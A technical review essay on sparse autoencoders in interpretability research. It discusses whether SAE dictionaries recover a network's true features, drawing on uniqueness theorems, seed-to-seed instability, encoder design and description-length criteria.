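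Other methods are designed to produce latents that overlap less. *C²R* (2026) reports the lowest absorption and composition among the designs it compares, including on a model with about 8 billion parameters. Like Bussmann and colleagues, it measures composition by averaging each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent. Latents can score low on this measure without corresponding to any features. For example, 65,536 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would score only about 0.09, and a meta-SAE would barely decompose them. A low score is therefore informative only if the SAE also reconstructs activations well, and even then it shows that the latents are distinct from one another, not that they are the network's primitives.

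### Features with more than one dimension

Some primitives may not be single directions at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature to occupy a plane or a larger space, and ask when such a feature is only a collection of smaller ones. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

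- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never overlap, and in one of them $b$ is always zero. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed had its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift separates it into independent parts or turns it into a mixture. In the toy experiment on colours and shapes, when the two strengths were always equal, every point lay on one of two diagonals. The data were therefore a mixture, and the SAEs learned the correct directions by learning the diagonals. When the strengths varied independently, the data separated along the experimenters' axes, so learning the diagonals was a mistake.

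Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes. They grouped similar SAE latents from GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by how hard each was to separate. One of the highest-ranked contained the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle. No rotation made its two coordinates independent, because on a circle each coordinate limits the possible values of the other. Across all rotations, the lowest mutual information between the coordinates was 0.95 bits, compared with zero for independent coordinates.

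An SAE splits this circle across separate latents. Two latents can cover only part of the plane, because their values cannot be negative, and most points in that part would need both to be active. A sparser solution places many latents around the circle, with different ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Each looks like a simple concept, but the network may be using the whole circle.

To test this, the researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the model's activation from one day's position on the circle to another's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" also fell slightly towards Sunday on the circle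 and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time.

GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only eight of the problems, so an irreducible shape in the activations does not prove that the model can use it for this kind of arithmetic. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and that they found few other multidimensional features they could interpret.

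### Does "decomposable" mean "not primitive"?

One could argue from the work on meta-SAEs that "Einstein" is not primitive for GPT-2, because a meta-SAE can decompose the "Einstein" latent. This argument needs four premises.

- The latent's direction is a sum of a few simpler directions.
- Those simpler directions represent features of the network.
- The network uses the latent's direction through those parts.
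- If a network uses something through its parts, it does not treat that thing as primitive.

There is good but partial evidence that the Einstein direction is a sum. Across the dictionary, the meta-latents leave 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. The meta-latents listed for Einstein would also fit Johann Encke, a nineteenth-century German astronomer, so the part that the meta-SAE leaves out may be what identifies Einstein, and it could be a primitive direction. Levinson, who wants latents to be as atomic as possible, grants that Einstein may still warrant a dictionary element.

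It is harder to show that the simpler directions a meta-SAE finds are the network's own features. They resemble the latents of smaller SAEs, but those SAEs are trained by the same method, and stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. Some of the parts also look like associations rather than components. For example, Californian cities are not part of the Android operating system, though texts about Android probably mention them often. A meta-SAE finds what the latents' directions have in common, which may be what the concepts consist of or only what tends to occur near them.

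Interventions can test whether the network uses the parts. Chanin and colleagues did this for "short" and found that the "starts with S" component alone accounted for the latent's effect on spelling. The evidence for "Einstein" is only geometry and labels. A comparable experiment would remove the "German" component and check whether GPT-2 got worse at predicting Einstein's nationality while still connecting him with relativity.

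The weekday circle shows why this experiment matters, because a good decomposition of it would not reveal simpler units that the network uses separately. Two coordinates describe every day exactly, and a meta-SAE could probably rebuild all seven directions from a few meta-latents. But Mistral's answers depend on the angle around the circle, which requires both coordinates.

The final premise is close to a definition, but it doesn't rule out a network using the same direction in more than one way. For example, GPT-2 might use only the "German" component of the "Einstein" direction to predict Einstein's nationality, but the whole direction to predict the word "relativity". "Einstein" would then be a compound in the first computation and a primitive in the second.

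## Whether the activations determine one dictionary

A meta-SAE decomposes the latents of one particular dictionary. If the original SAE had been trained from a different random seed, that dictionary might have had no "Einstein" latent. A dictionary is canonical only if every correct method would produce it, and a good fit to the activations does not show that.

### Why a good fit is not enough

Put the activations in the columns of a matrix $X$, the dictionary's directions in the columns of $D$, and the codes in the columns of $S$. If $X = DS$, then for every invertible matrix $R$

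$$X = DS = (DR)(R^{-1}S)$$

The directions in $DR$ are mixtures of those in $D$, yet the two dictionaries fit equally well. More data would not distinguish them, because the identity holds for every activation. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this identity to argue that nobody can recover a network's concepts without a further principle for choosing among the solutions. The choice matters in practice because removing one latent has a different effect under each dictionary.

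We can choose between dictionaries by preferring sparse codes. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activations are (2, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). With the true directions, each activation needs one non-zero value. If we turn the dictionary by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each needs two. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that if $R^{-1}$ turns every code with at most $k$ non-zero values into another such code, and $k$ is smaller than the length of the code, then $R$ can only reorder and rescale the directions.

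Without sparsity, the data may contain no information about the original directions. If the two coordinates were independent draws from the same normal distribution, the points would form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Locatello and colleagues published a more general result of this kind in 2019. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that an autoencoder's latents need not match the concepts behind the data unless its design contains assumptions that fit how the data arose. An SAE's main assumption is sparsity, so the case that it has found the right directions depends on whether the network's features are sparse.

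### The uniqueness theorem

Hillar and Sommer showed that sparsity can be enough even when a dictionary has more directions than dimensions. Let the dictionary $D$ have $m$ directions and let each code have at most $k$ non-zero values. Their main premise, the spark condition, is that two different codes of this kind never produce the same activation:

$$D s_1 = D s_2 \;\Rightarrow\; s_1 = s_2$$

The difference between two such codes has at most $2k$ non-zero values, so the condition holds exactly when any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent. If the condition holds and the data contain enough different codes, any dictionary with $m$ directions that reproduces every activation using at most $k$ of them is the same as $D$, apart from order and scale.

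The proof is short for $k = 1$. Each activation lies along one direction of $D$ and must also lie along one direction of the rival dictionary. Two directions of $D$ cannot match the same rival direction, because they would then be parallel, which would violate the spark condition. Both dictionaries have $m$ directions, so the directions match one to one. When $k = 2$, each pair of directions in $D$ spans a plane. If every such plane contains enough activations, the rival dictionary must generate the same planes, and the directions of $D$ are the lines where these planes meet.

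The sufficient number of codes can be very large. Hillar and Sommer's construction uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ codes, which is 940,800 for 16 directions and $k$ = 3. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) reduces this to 17,936. But for an SAE with 16,384 latents and $k$ = 64, the binomial coefficient alone is about $10^{180}$. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so much less data may be enough, though the theorems can't guarantee this for SAEs of realistic size.

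Real activations may also violate the premises. The weekday circle puts seven directions in one plane, where any three are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for every $k$ above 1. Garfinkle and Hillar do not require every combination of features to appear in the data, but they do require each feature to be the only one common to all the combinations that contain it. "Dachshund" also fails this condition if "dog" is active whenever it is, much as Carnap's quasi-analysis failed on companions.

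Garfinkle and Hillar do relax two other premises, allowing a limited amount of noise and a learned dictionary that is larger than the true one. For example, suppose 100 features form a 10-by-10 grid and each activation combines the features of one row or one column. A learned dictionary with 110 directions must then contain at least 90 of the true feature directions, up to an error proportional to the noise.

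In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) also compare dictionaries of different sizes. They prove that, under similar assumptions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active features than the true dictionary needs, and that one with fewer directions must sometimes use at least twice as many active features as the true one. This is a stronger form of uniqueness, but the theorem does not cover every dictionary an SAE might learn. For example, it does not cover one with latents for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" if the third direction is the sum of the other two.

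Even when the data do determine the dictionary, training may not find it. In a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) generated 50,000 eight-dimensional activations, each combining three of 16 random directions. One of Hillar and Sommer's bounds for random codes gives a 95 per cent chance that the dictionary is unique with 44,800 samples. A TopK SAE recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, but an ordinary ReLU SAE reached only 0.63. That is poor in eight dimensions, because a random direction has about a three-in-four chance of a cosine similarity above 0.6 with at least one of 16 others, ignoring sign.

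Barin-Pacela and colleagues found the same kind of failure in larger synthetic tests. When they supplied the true dictionary, a standard algorithm recovered the codes almost perfectly. But the dictionaries SAEs learned pointed in substantially wrong directions, and a better method of computing the codes did not compensate for these errors. So if two SAEs disagree, either the activations allow several dictionaries or at least one SAE has missed the right one.

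### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, but researchers can check whether repeated training runs produce the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

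An SAE's latents come in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match the latents of one run to those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, because among 32,768 random directions in the model's 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would have a similarity of only about 0.15.

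The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off well above zero.

Some of these orphan latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss a latent that a person would find sensible.

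The overlap between Paulo and Belrose's SAEs fell as they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90 per cent of latents matched. SAEs can also overlap because they start from the same random initialization. Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in its original Gemma Scope collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect this contributed to another team's success in matching latents across layers.

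They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in the SAE's loss function, and conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list. But this explanation weakens the case for their conclusion. If runs disagree because they get stuck in different local optima, a better optimiser might still find one best dictionary. The experiment shows that current training does not reliably find one.

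### What the unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 seeds on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. They counted a latent as present in another run if some decoder direction there had a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Stable latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5 per cent. All the SAEs below had 16,384 latents.

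| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 4% |

The first two SAEs explain the same share of the variance, but the more stable one needs almost three times as many active latents. More training reduced the instability of the TopK SAE, but about 8 per cent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

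Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Automatic labels mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent of stable ones. Much of what changes from seed to seed is therefore fine detail about spelling and punctuation.

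Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable directions from one run lie in roughly the same subspace as those from another. They attribute this to the choice of $R$, with each run dividing that subspace along different axes. They tested this explanation on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, as expected when the spark condition fails.

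The evidence from GPT-2 is much weaker. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable directions occupy 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500 of them. Two runs could share a region that large and have little else in common. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Measuring and raising consistency

Song and colleagues think the pessimism about seeds has gone too far. They measure consistency by pairing the $n$ directions of two dictionaries as well as possible and averaging the similarities, ignoring signs:

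$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Here $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 160M scored 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. The score is an average similarity, so it is not comparable with the shares of matched latents that Paulo and Belrose report. An average of 0.80 could mean that every latent has a partner with similarity 0.80, or that four-fifths have a partner with similarity 1 and the rest have a partner with similarity 0. In one comparison, 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58.

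The average rose with how often a latent was active, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose, and separately Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. The ReLU SAEs in Song and colleagues' study had many rarely active latents that lowered the average, which may explain part of the conflict, but nobody has run the comparison that would settle it.

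SAEs can find real features even when their consistency across training runs is low. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data made from 80 true directions. The SAEs matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another at only 0.77, because different runs used their spare latents differently.

Fel and colleagues changed the SAE itself. In their archetypal SAE, each decoder direction has to be a weighted average of points $c_j$ that summarise the data, and a relaxed version allows a small deviation $\epsilon_i$:

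$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, c_j + \epsilon_i, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

The points are 32,000 cluster centres, which stay fixed while training adjusts the weights and deviations. On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5 to 89.3 per cent.

Part of this gain in stability may come from how the directions are initialised. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, in a fixed order, so runs that share the centres start with the same dictionary. If training never moved the directions, those runs would get the maximum stability score of 1, so a high score is useful only alongside other evidence.

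Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and tested whether single latents could be used to detect which objects were present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94 per cent with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent with a TopK SAE. The gap is larger than it looks, because always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 per cent, depending on how many kinds of object there were. But they set the number of latents to the number of objects, which they could not do for a network whose features they did not know.

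In a simpler approach, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly retrained the result. The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. The method requires training several SAEs to get one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends at least reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

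Reconstruction loss is a bad substitute for such a report. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations about as well as the reference, but by Paulo and Belrose's criterion it shared only 29 per cent of its latents with the reference. With 5 million tokens it shared 2 per cent, though its reconstructions were only slightly worse. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grow, but they assume that the best dictionary is unique, which is the point in dispute.

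### Other training data and other models

If there is one true dictionary, SAEs of different sizes and SAEs trained on different texts should still find some of the same features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg derive this from their theory, arguing that a small SAE with the right sparsity learns the most common features, and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones.

They tested the prediction on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the latents in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Between SAEs trained on different kinds of text, 26 to 59 per cent of latents matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, usually matched none of the latents and never more than 15 per cent. Some general features disappeared as the SAEs grew but came back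 in still larger ones, which is hard to explain if widening a dictionary only makes it more fine-grained.

These results are the best evidence that the model, rather than the training run, determines part of the dictionary. They fit the finding that common latents are the most reproducible. They don't establish whether the model also determines the rest of the dictionary, and since both models produce embeddings of whole texts, the figures may not hold for the inner layers of a chatbot.

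Comparing different models is harder because their activations have unrelated coordinates, and often different numbers of coordinates, so the cosine between a direction in one model and a direction in another is meaningless. Researchers instead have to compare what the latents respond to in the same text. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that the feature spaces of different language models are similar as wholes. This is weaker than finding the same features, since the directions in $D$ and $DR$ also span the same space, however much they differ individually.

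### Random networks and readable labels

Sensible labels are weak evidence that a dictionary is even roughly right, because SAEs trained on random networks can produce them too. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with its random initial weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but automatic labels could still score highly. Heap and colleagues reported plausible labels for random transformers in 2025, and Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in 2023 with a transformer whose weights they had shuffled.

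A likely reason is that an untrained transformer's activations still depend on which token it receives, so a latent can have an accurate label that describes the text rather than anything the network has learned.

The same problem arises for trained networks, because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues were almost as readable as fully trained ones. Paulo and Belrose's orphans make it worse, since two runs can each have well-labelled latents that the other lacks. If many dictionaries for the same activations would have readable labels, readability gives little reason to prefer one of them. It is still useful for the smaller task of finding out what a given latent responds to.

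Stability distinguished the trained GPT-2 from the random one, so it is a better test than labels. But a stable dictionary can still be wrong. For example, if green never occurs without black, training may produce the same mixture of the two from every seed.

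## The decisions that fix a dictionary

If every seed produces the same mixture of black and green, the mixture comes from the training method, which a researcher chose. The researcher decides where in the network to read activations, which data to use, how many latents to allow, how many may be active at once, and which nonlinearity the encoder applies. Each decision involves an assumption about the network's features.

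### Place, data, width and sparsity

Training an SAE on one layer assumes that the features of interest are fully present there. The choice of layer also affects what kind of latents the SAE learns. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) described 1,000 latents per layer of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B in a small formal language, and found that latents in later layers needed longer and more abstract descriptions.

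Researchers who choose the training data assume that the features occur in it often enough for the SAE to give them latents. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They replaced the activations involved in this task with SAE reconstructions. An SAE trained on sentences of this type preserved the model's performance well, but one trained on general web text did not. They suspect that the narrower data suited the task better.

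Width limits how many distinctions the dictionary can represent. The training loss doesn't show where to stop increasing it, since the error was still falling at the largest size Leask and colleagues tried. The sparsity setting is a guess about how many features are active at once. A TopK SAE allows the same number for every token, whether it is a comma or the name of a disease.

### What each encoder can find

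The nonlinearity looks like a technical detail, but Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that it restricts which concepts a single latent can pick out. Let $v$ be the list of numbers that the encoder computes before it applies the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity replaces $v$ with the nearest point in an allowed set $S$:

$$\Pi_S(v)=\arg\min_{\pi\in S}\lVert \pi-v\rVert_2^2$$

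For ReLU, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, the lists must also have at most $k$ non-zero values. If $v$ is (3, −1, 2), ReLU gives (3, 0, 2), and TopK with $k$ = 1 gives (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines two such steps.

The next step is to find each latent's receptive field, the set of activations that make it active. A ReLU latent with encoder row $w_i$ and offset $b_i$ is active when $w_i\cdot x+b_i>0$, so its receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true for JumpReLU. A TopK latent is active when $w_i\cdot x$ is positive and among the $k$ largest values. Multiplying $x$ by a positive number doesn't change the signs or order of these values, so whether the latent is active depends on the direction of $x$ but not its length. Its receptive field is therefore made of flat-sided cones with their tips at the origin, or at the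 offset if the SAE subtracts one first.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent can respond to one concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all others. For a TopK latent to do the same, concepts must differ in angle. TopK's fixed $k$ is also appropriate only if all concepts need the same number of latents.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on six clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. The clusters lay in directions 60 degrees apart, alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. One inner cluster was at (1, 0), and the three outer ones were at about (1.5, 2.6), (1.5, −2.6) and (−3, 0). The outer clusters form a triangle around that inner cluster, so any half-plane that contains it also contains at least one outer cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one.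 F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. A ReLU latent can therefore fail to isolate a concept even when the concept has its own direction.

TopK did only moderately well on both kinds of cluster. In principle it could separate all six by angle with $k$ = 1 and one latent per direction, but the smallest $k$ tested was 4. Its other assumption failed more clearly in a test with five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters. BatchTopK SAEs should be less affected because they fix only the average number of active latents.

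Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder without these two limits, called SpaDE. It gives each latent a location $w_i$ instead of a direction, and computes the code from distances:

$$z=\mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert x-w_i\rVert_2^2\big)$$

Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is nearest to its input. With $\lambda$ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both inner and outer clusters. They also did best on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where the concepts were parts of speech, and on DINOv2 with images from ten classes.

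The two-dimensional case exaggerates the difficulty for ReLU, because it is much harder for a few clusters to surround another in hundreds of dimensions. The results on trained networks suggest some difficulty remains. All the experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, but a compositional basis must also represent concepts that occur together. SpaDE may be poorly suited to these because its latent values always sum to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. For example, the value for "yellow" might have to fall when "shovel" appears.

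*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the underlying choice as whether to treat concepts as directions or as points. Directions let reconstructions extend indefinitely within a cone, while points confine them to the shape that has those points as its corners. The weekday circle, for example, would be represented by a few directions whose plane contains it under the first view, and by landmark points around it under the second.

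### Error against sparsity

Researchers usually compare dictionaries by plotting reconstruction error against the average number of active latents, called $L_0$. A dictionary is better if it has lower error at the same $L_0$. This comparison needs no labels and no theory of what the features are.

However, the measure does not reliably distinguish dictionaries that find concepts from those that miss them. In the experiment with six clusters, all four kinds of SAE ended with similar errors. Like the L1 penalty, the measure rewards compounds. If features A and B occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and together with probability $p_{AB}$, a latent for the combination lowers $L_0$ from $p_A+p_B$ to $p_A+p_B-p_{AB}$ without changing the reconstructions, even if the two features rarely occur together.

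Defenders of reconstruction error can answer that a high error proves a dictionary has left something out, and that comparing dictionaries of equal width rules out extreme cases such as one latent per activation. Reconstruction error is therefore useful for rejecting dictionaries, but much weaker as a basis for choosing between two that both reconstruct well.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a given accuracy. Imagine sending activations to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, you have to send its position in a list of $D$ latents, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and its value, which takes $B$ bits. The total is at most about

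$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary usually lowers $L_0$ but raises $\log_2 D$, so the formula penalises extreme width. Goodman measured the simplicity of a system's primitives, whereas this measures how briefly the primitives describe the data. With $B$ = 7, the results for GPT-2 Small are:

| Method | Active latents | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the activation itself | none | none | 5,376 |
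| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but they multiplied by the 7 bits where their formula adds them. The corrected figure still favours the SAE, though by much less, and the SAE is the only one of the three methods that loses information. The stronger argument against the last method is that sending its enormous dictionary also takes bits, which the formula leaves out.

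If the sender and receiver know how often each latent is active, they can use shorter messages. The average cost of an on-off latent that is active with probability $p$ is then its entropy:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose "red" and "triangle" each occur in 10 per cent of activations, and occur together in 5 per cent. A researcher could add a latent for "red triangle", then split it into equally common latents for different contexts, all with the same decoder direction.

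| Dictionary | $L_0$ | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Red, triangle | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Red alone, triangle alone, red triangle | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| The same, with "red triangle" split in two | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| The same, with "red triangle" split in four | 0.15 | 0.96 |

The compound latent saves bits at first because the two features often occur together. Further splitting adds bits without improving the reconstruction. If "red" and "triangle" were independent, they would occur together only 1 per cent of the time. Even the first compound would then add slightly more bits than it saved (0.95 against 0.94), although $L_0$ would still fall.

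These totals add up the cost of each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify this with a requirement they call independent additivity. If $e$ is the explanation of a code and $z_i$ is the part contributed by latent $i$, then

$$e(z)\approx\sum_i e(z_i)$$

A person should be able to understand each active latent on its own and then combine the explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". "Fake shovel" doesn't combine this way, because the explanation of "shovel" would have to change. Explanations can fail to combine even when the decoder is linear, since linearity only guarantees that the vectors add.

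Separate counting is also the part of the criterion most open to attack. A sender who described each code as a whole would need 0.85 bits with either of the first two dictionaries, because each dictionary's code can be translated exactly into the other's. The criterion therefore ranks one above the other only because it counts latents one at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues can reasonably reply that people also have to read latents one at a time, since nobody could study every possible combination.

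Counting bits does not remove the pressure towards absorption either. Suppose 10 per cent of activations concern animals, and half of those concern birds. Latents for "animal" and "bird" would take 0.76 bits, but latents for "bird" and "animal that is not a bird" would take only 0.57. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that "bird" is encoded only when "animal" is active. This takes very slightly fewer bits than the second pair, though both round to 0.57, but the researcher has to build the hierarchy into the dictionary.

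An experiment with SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits gives some support to the criterion of shortest description. It compared SAEs of different widths that had the same reconstruction error. Narrow SAEs learned small fragments, and the widest ones learned nearly whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which are sensible parts that can be reused in several digits. However, the experiment did not test a language model's activations, and a short description of activations need not be the one that the network's later layers use.

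### Performance on tasks

Another approach is to choose the most useful dictionary. *SAEBench* (2025) collects tests for usefulness. One, sparse probing, measures how well a few latents can detect a known property. Others measure whether changing some latents alters one property without disturbing the rest. These tests can identify dictionaries that reconstruct well but mix concepts.

The tests, however, are only indirect evidence about a network's features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers use them to judge small design changes, such as a different sparsity penalty, and that later work builds on whichever design scores best. If a test ranks SAEs wrongly, the whole field can end up building on a worse design. Researchers can check the tests on a synthetic model with about 16,000 known features, where they can compute each SAE's true quality.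 This check is sensible, but the synthetic activations are sparse sums of directions by design, so it cannot show how the tests behave when a network's features have some other form.

### Concepts chosen in advance

A researcher who already knows which concepts matter can build the dictionary from them. For the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues used three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. They computed the direction for each value of an attribute by averaging. For "Mary" as the next name (IO, for "indirect object"), it is

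$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb{E}[a\mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}]-\mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sentences. If the overall average were (2, 2) and the average for Mary were (3, 2), her direction would be (1, 0). The reconstruction is the overall average plus one direction for each attribute. To change the answer to another name, the researcher subtracts Mary's direction and adds the other name's.

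Makelov and colleagues call the imposed attributes a central limitation, because a network might divide the task differently. They chose these three because earlier work had found them in the mechanism GPT-2 uses for the task. They also tried a set that could in principle express more, and it learned to approximate the same features in a different form. This suggests the network had some influence on the result, at least for a task with a very regular structure.

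El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, apply a similar idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They assign each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", a block of ten numbers in the code. The block has the same learned values for every prompt that contains the concept and is zero for all others. After training on about 1,500 prompts, they changed brown hair to blond for characters with blue eyes, in settings where the training prompts had no blond, blue-eyed characters. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour was right in all of them. They admit that hair colour may be easy to edit and that edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

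For image models, the concepts can also come from a word list. SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) works with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. It describes an image's vector as a sparse sum of word vectors, so every unit has a label from the start, but it can use only concepts on the list. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) argues that fixed lists limit discovery and bias the labels, and that unlisted visual information can still leak into a prediction. It classifies images from written captions alone, which prevents this leak, though the caption may omit something important. *AnyBottle* (2026) argues that large fixed lists use far more concepts than most tasks need. It selects a small set for each task and tests what a concept means by intervening on it rather than comparing it with a vocabulary.

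Boggust and colleagues standardize the language of the labels without changing the directions. Their "semantic regexes" have three primitives: an exact string, a word in any of its forms, and a category such as colours. Modifiers add a context, combine patterns or make a part optional. For example, a latent for reporters covering a story is labelled as the word "cover", in any form, in the context of journalism. The team surveyed thousands of latents and added primitives until no more seemed necessary.

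These labels were about as accurate as ordinary English and much more repeatable. Given different samples of a latent's activity, the labelling model produced identical semantic regexes 33.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0 per cent for two methods that used English. A latent can still have several correct descriptions, and some are misleadingly short. The category "musician" describes a latent for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader could wrongly infer that "guitarist" would activate the latent. The three primitives accept any English word, so they provide a grammar for labels but not a fixed vocabulary of concepts.

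Developers can also train a whole language model around named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters in which users can strengthen or suppress individual concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says the design adds up contributions from more than 100,000 concepts, with a goal of millions. This removes one problem with SAEs, because the dictionary is part of the model rather than a later reconstruction of it.

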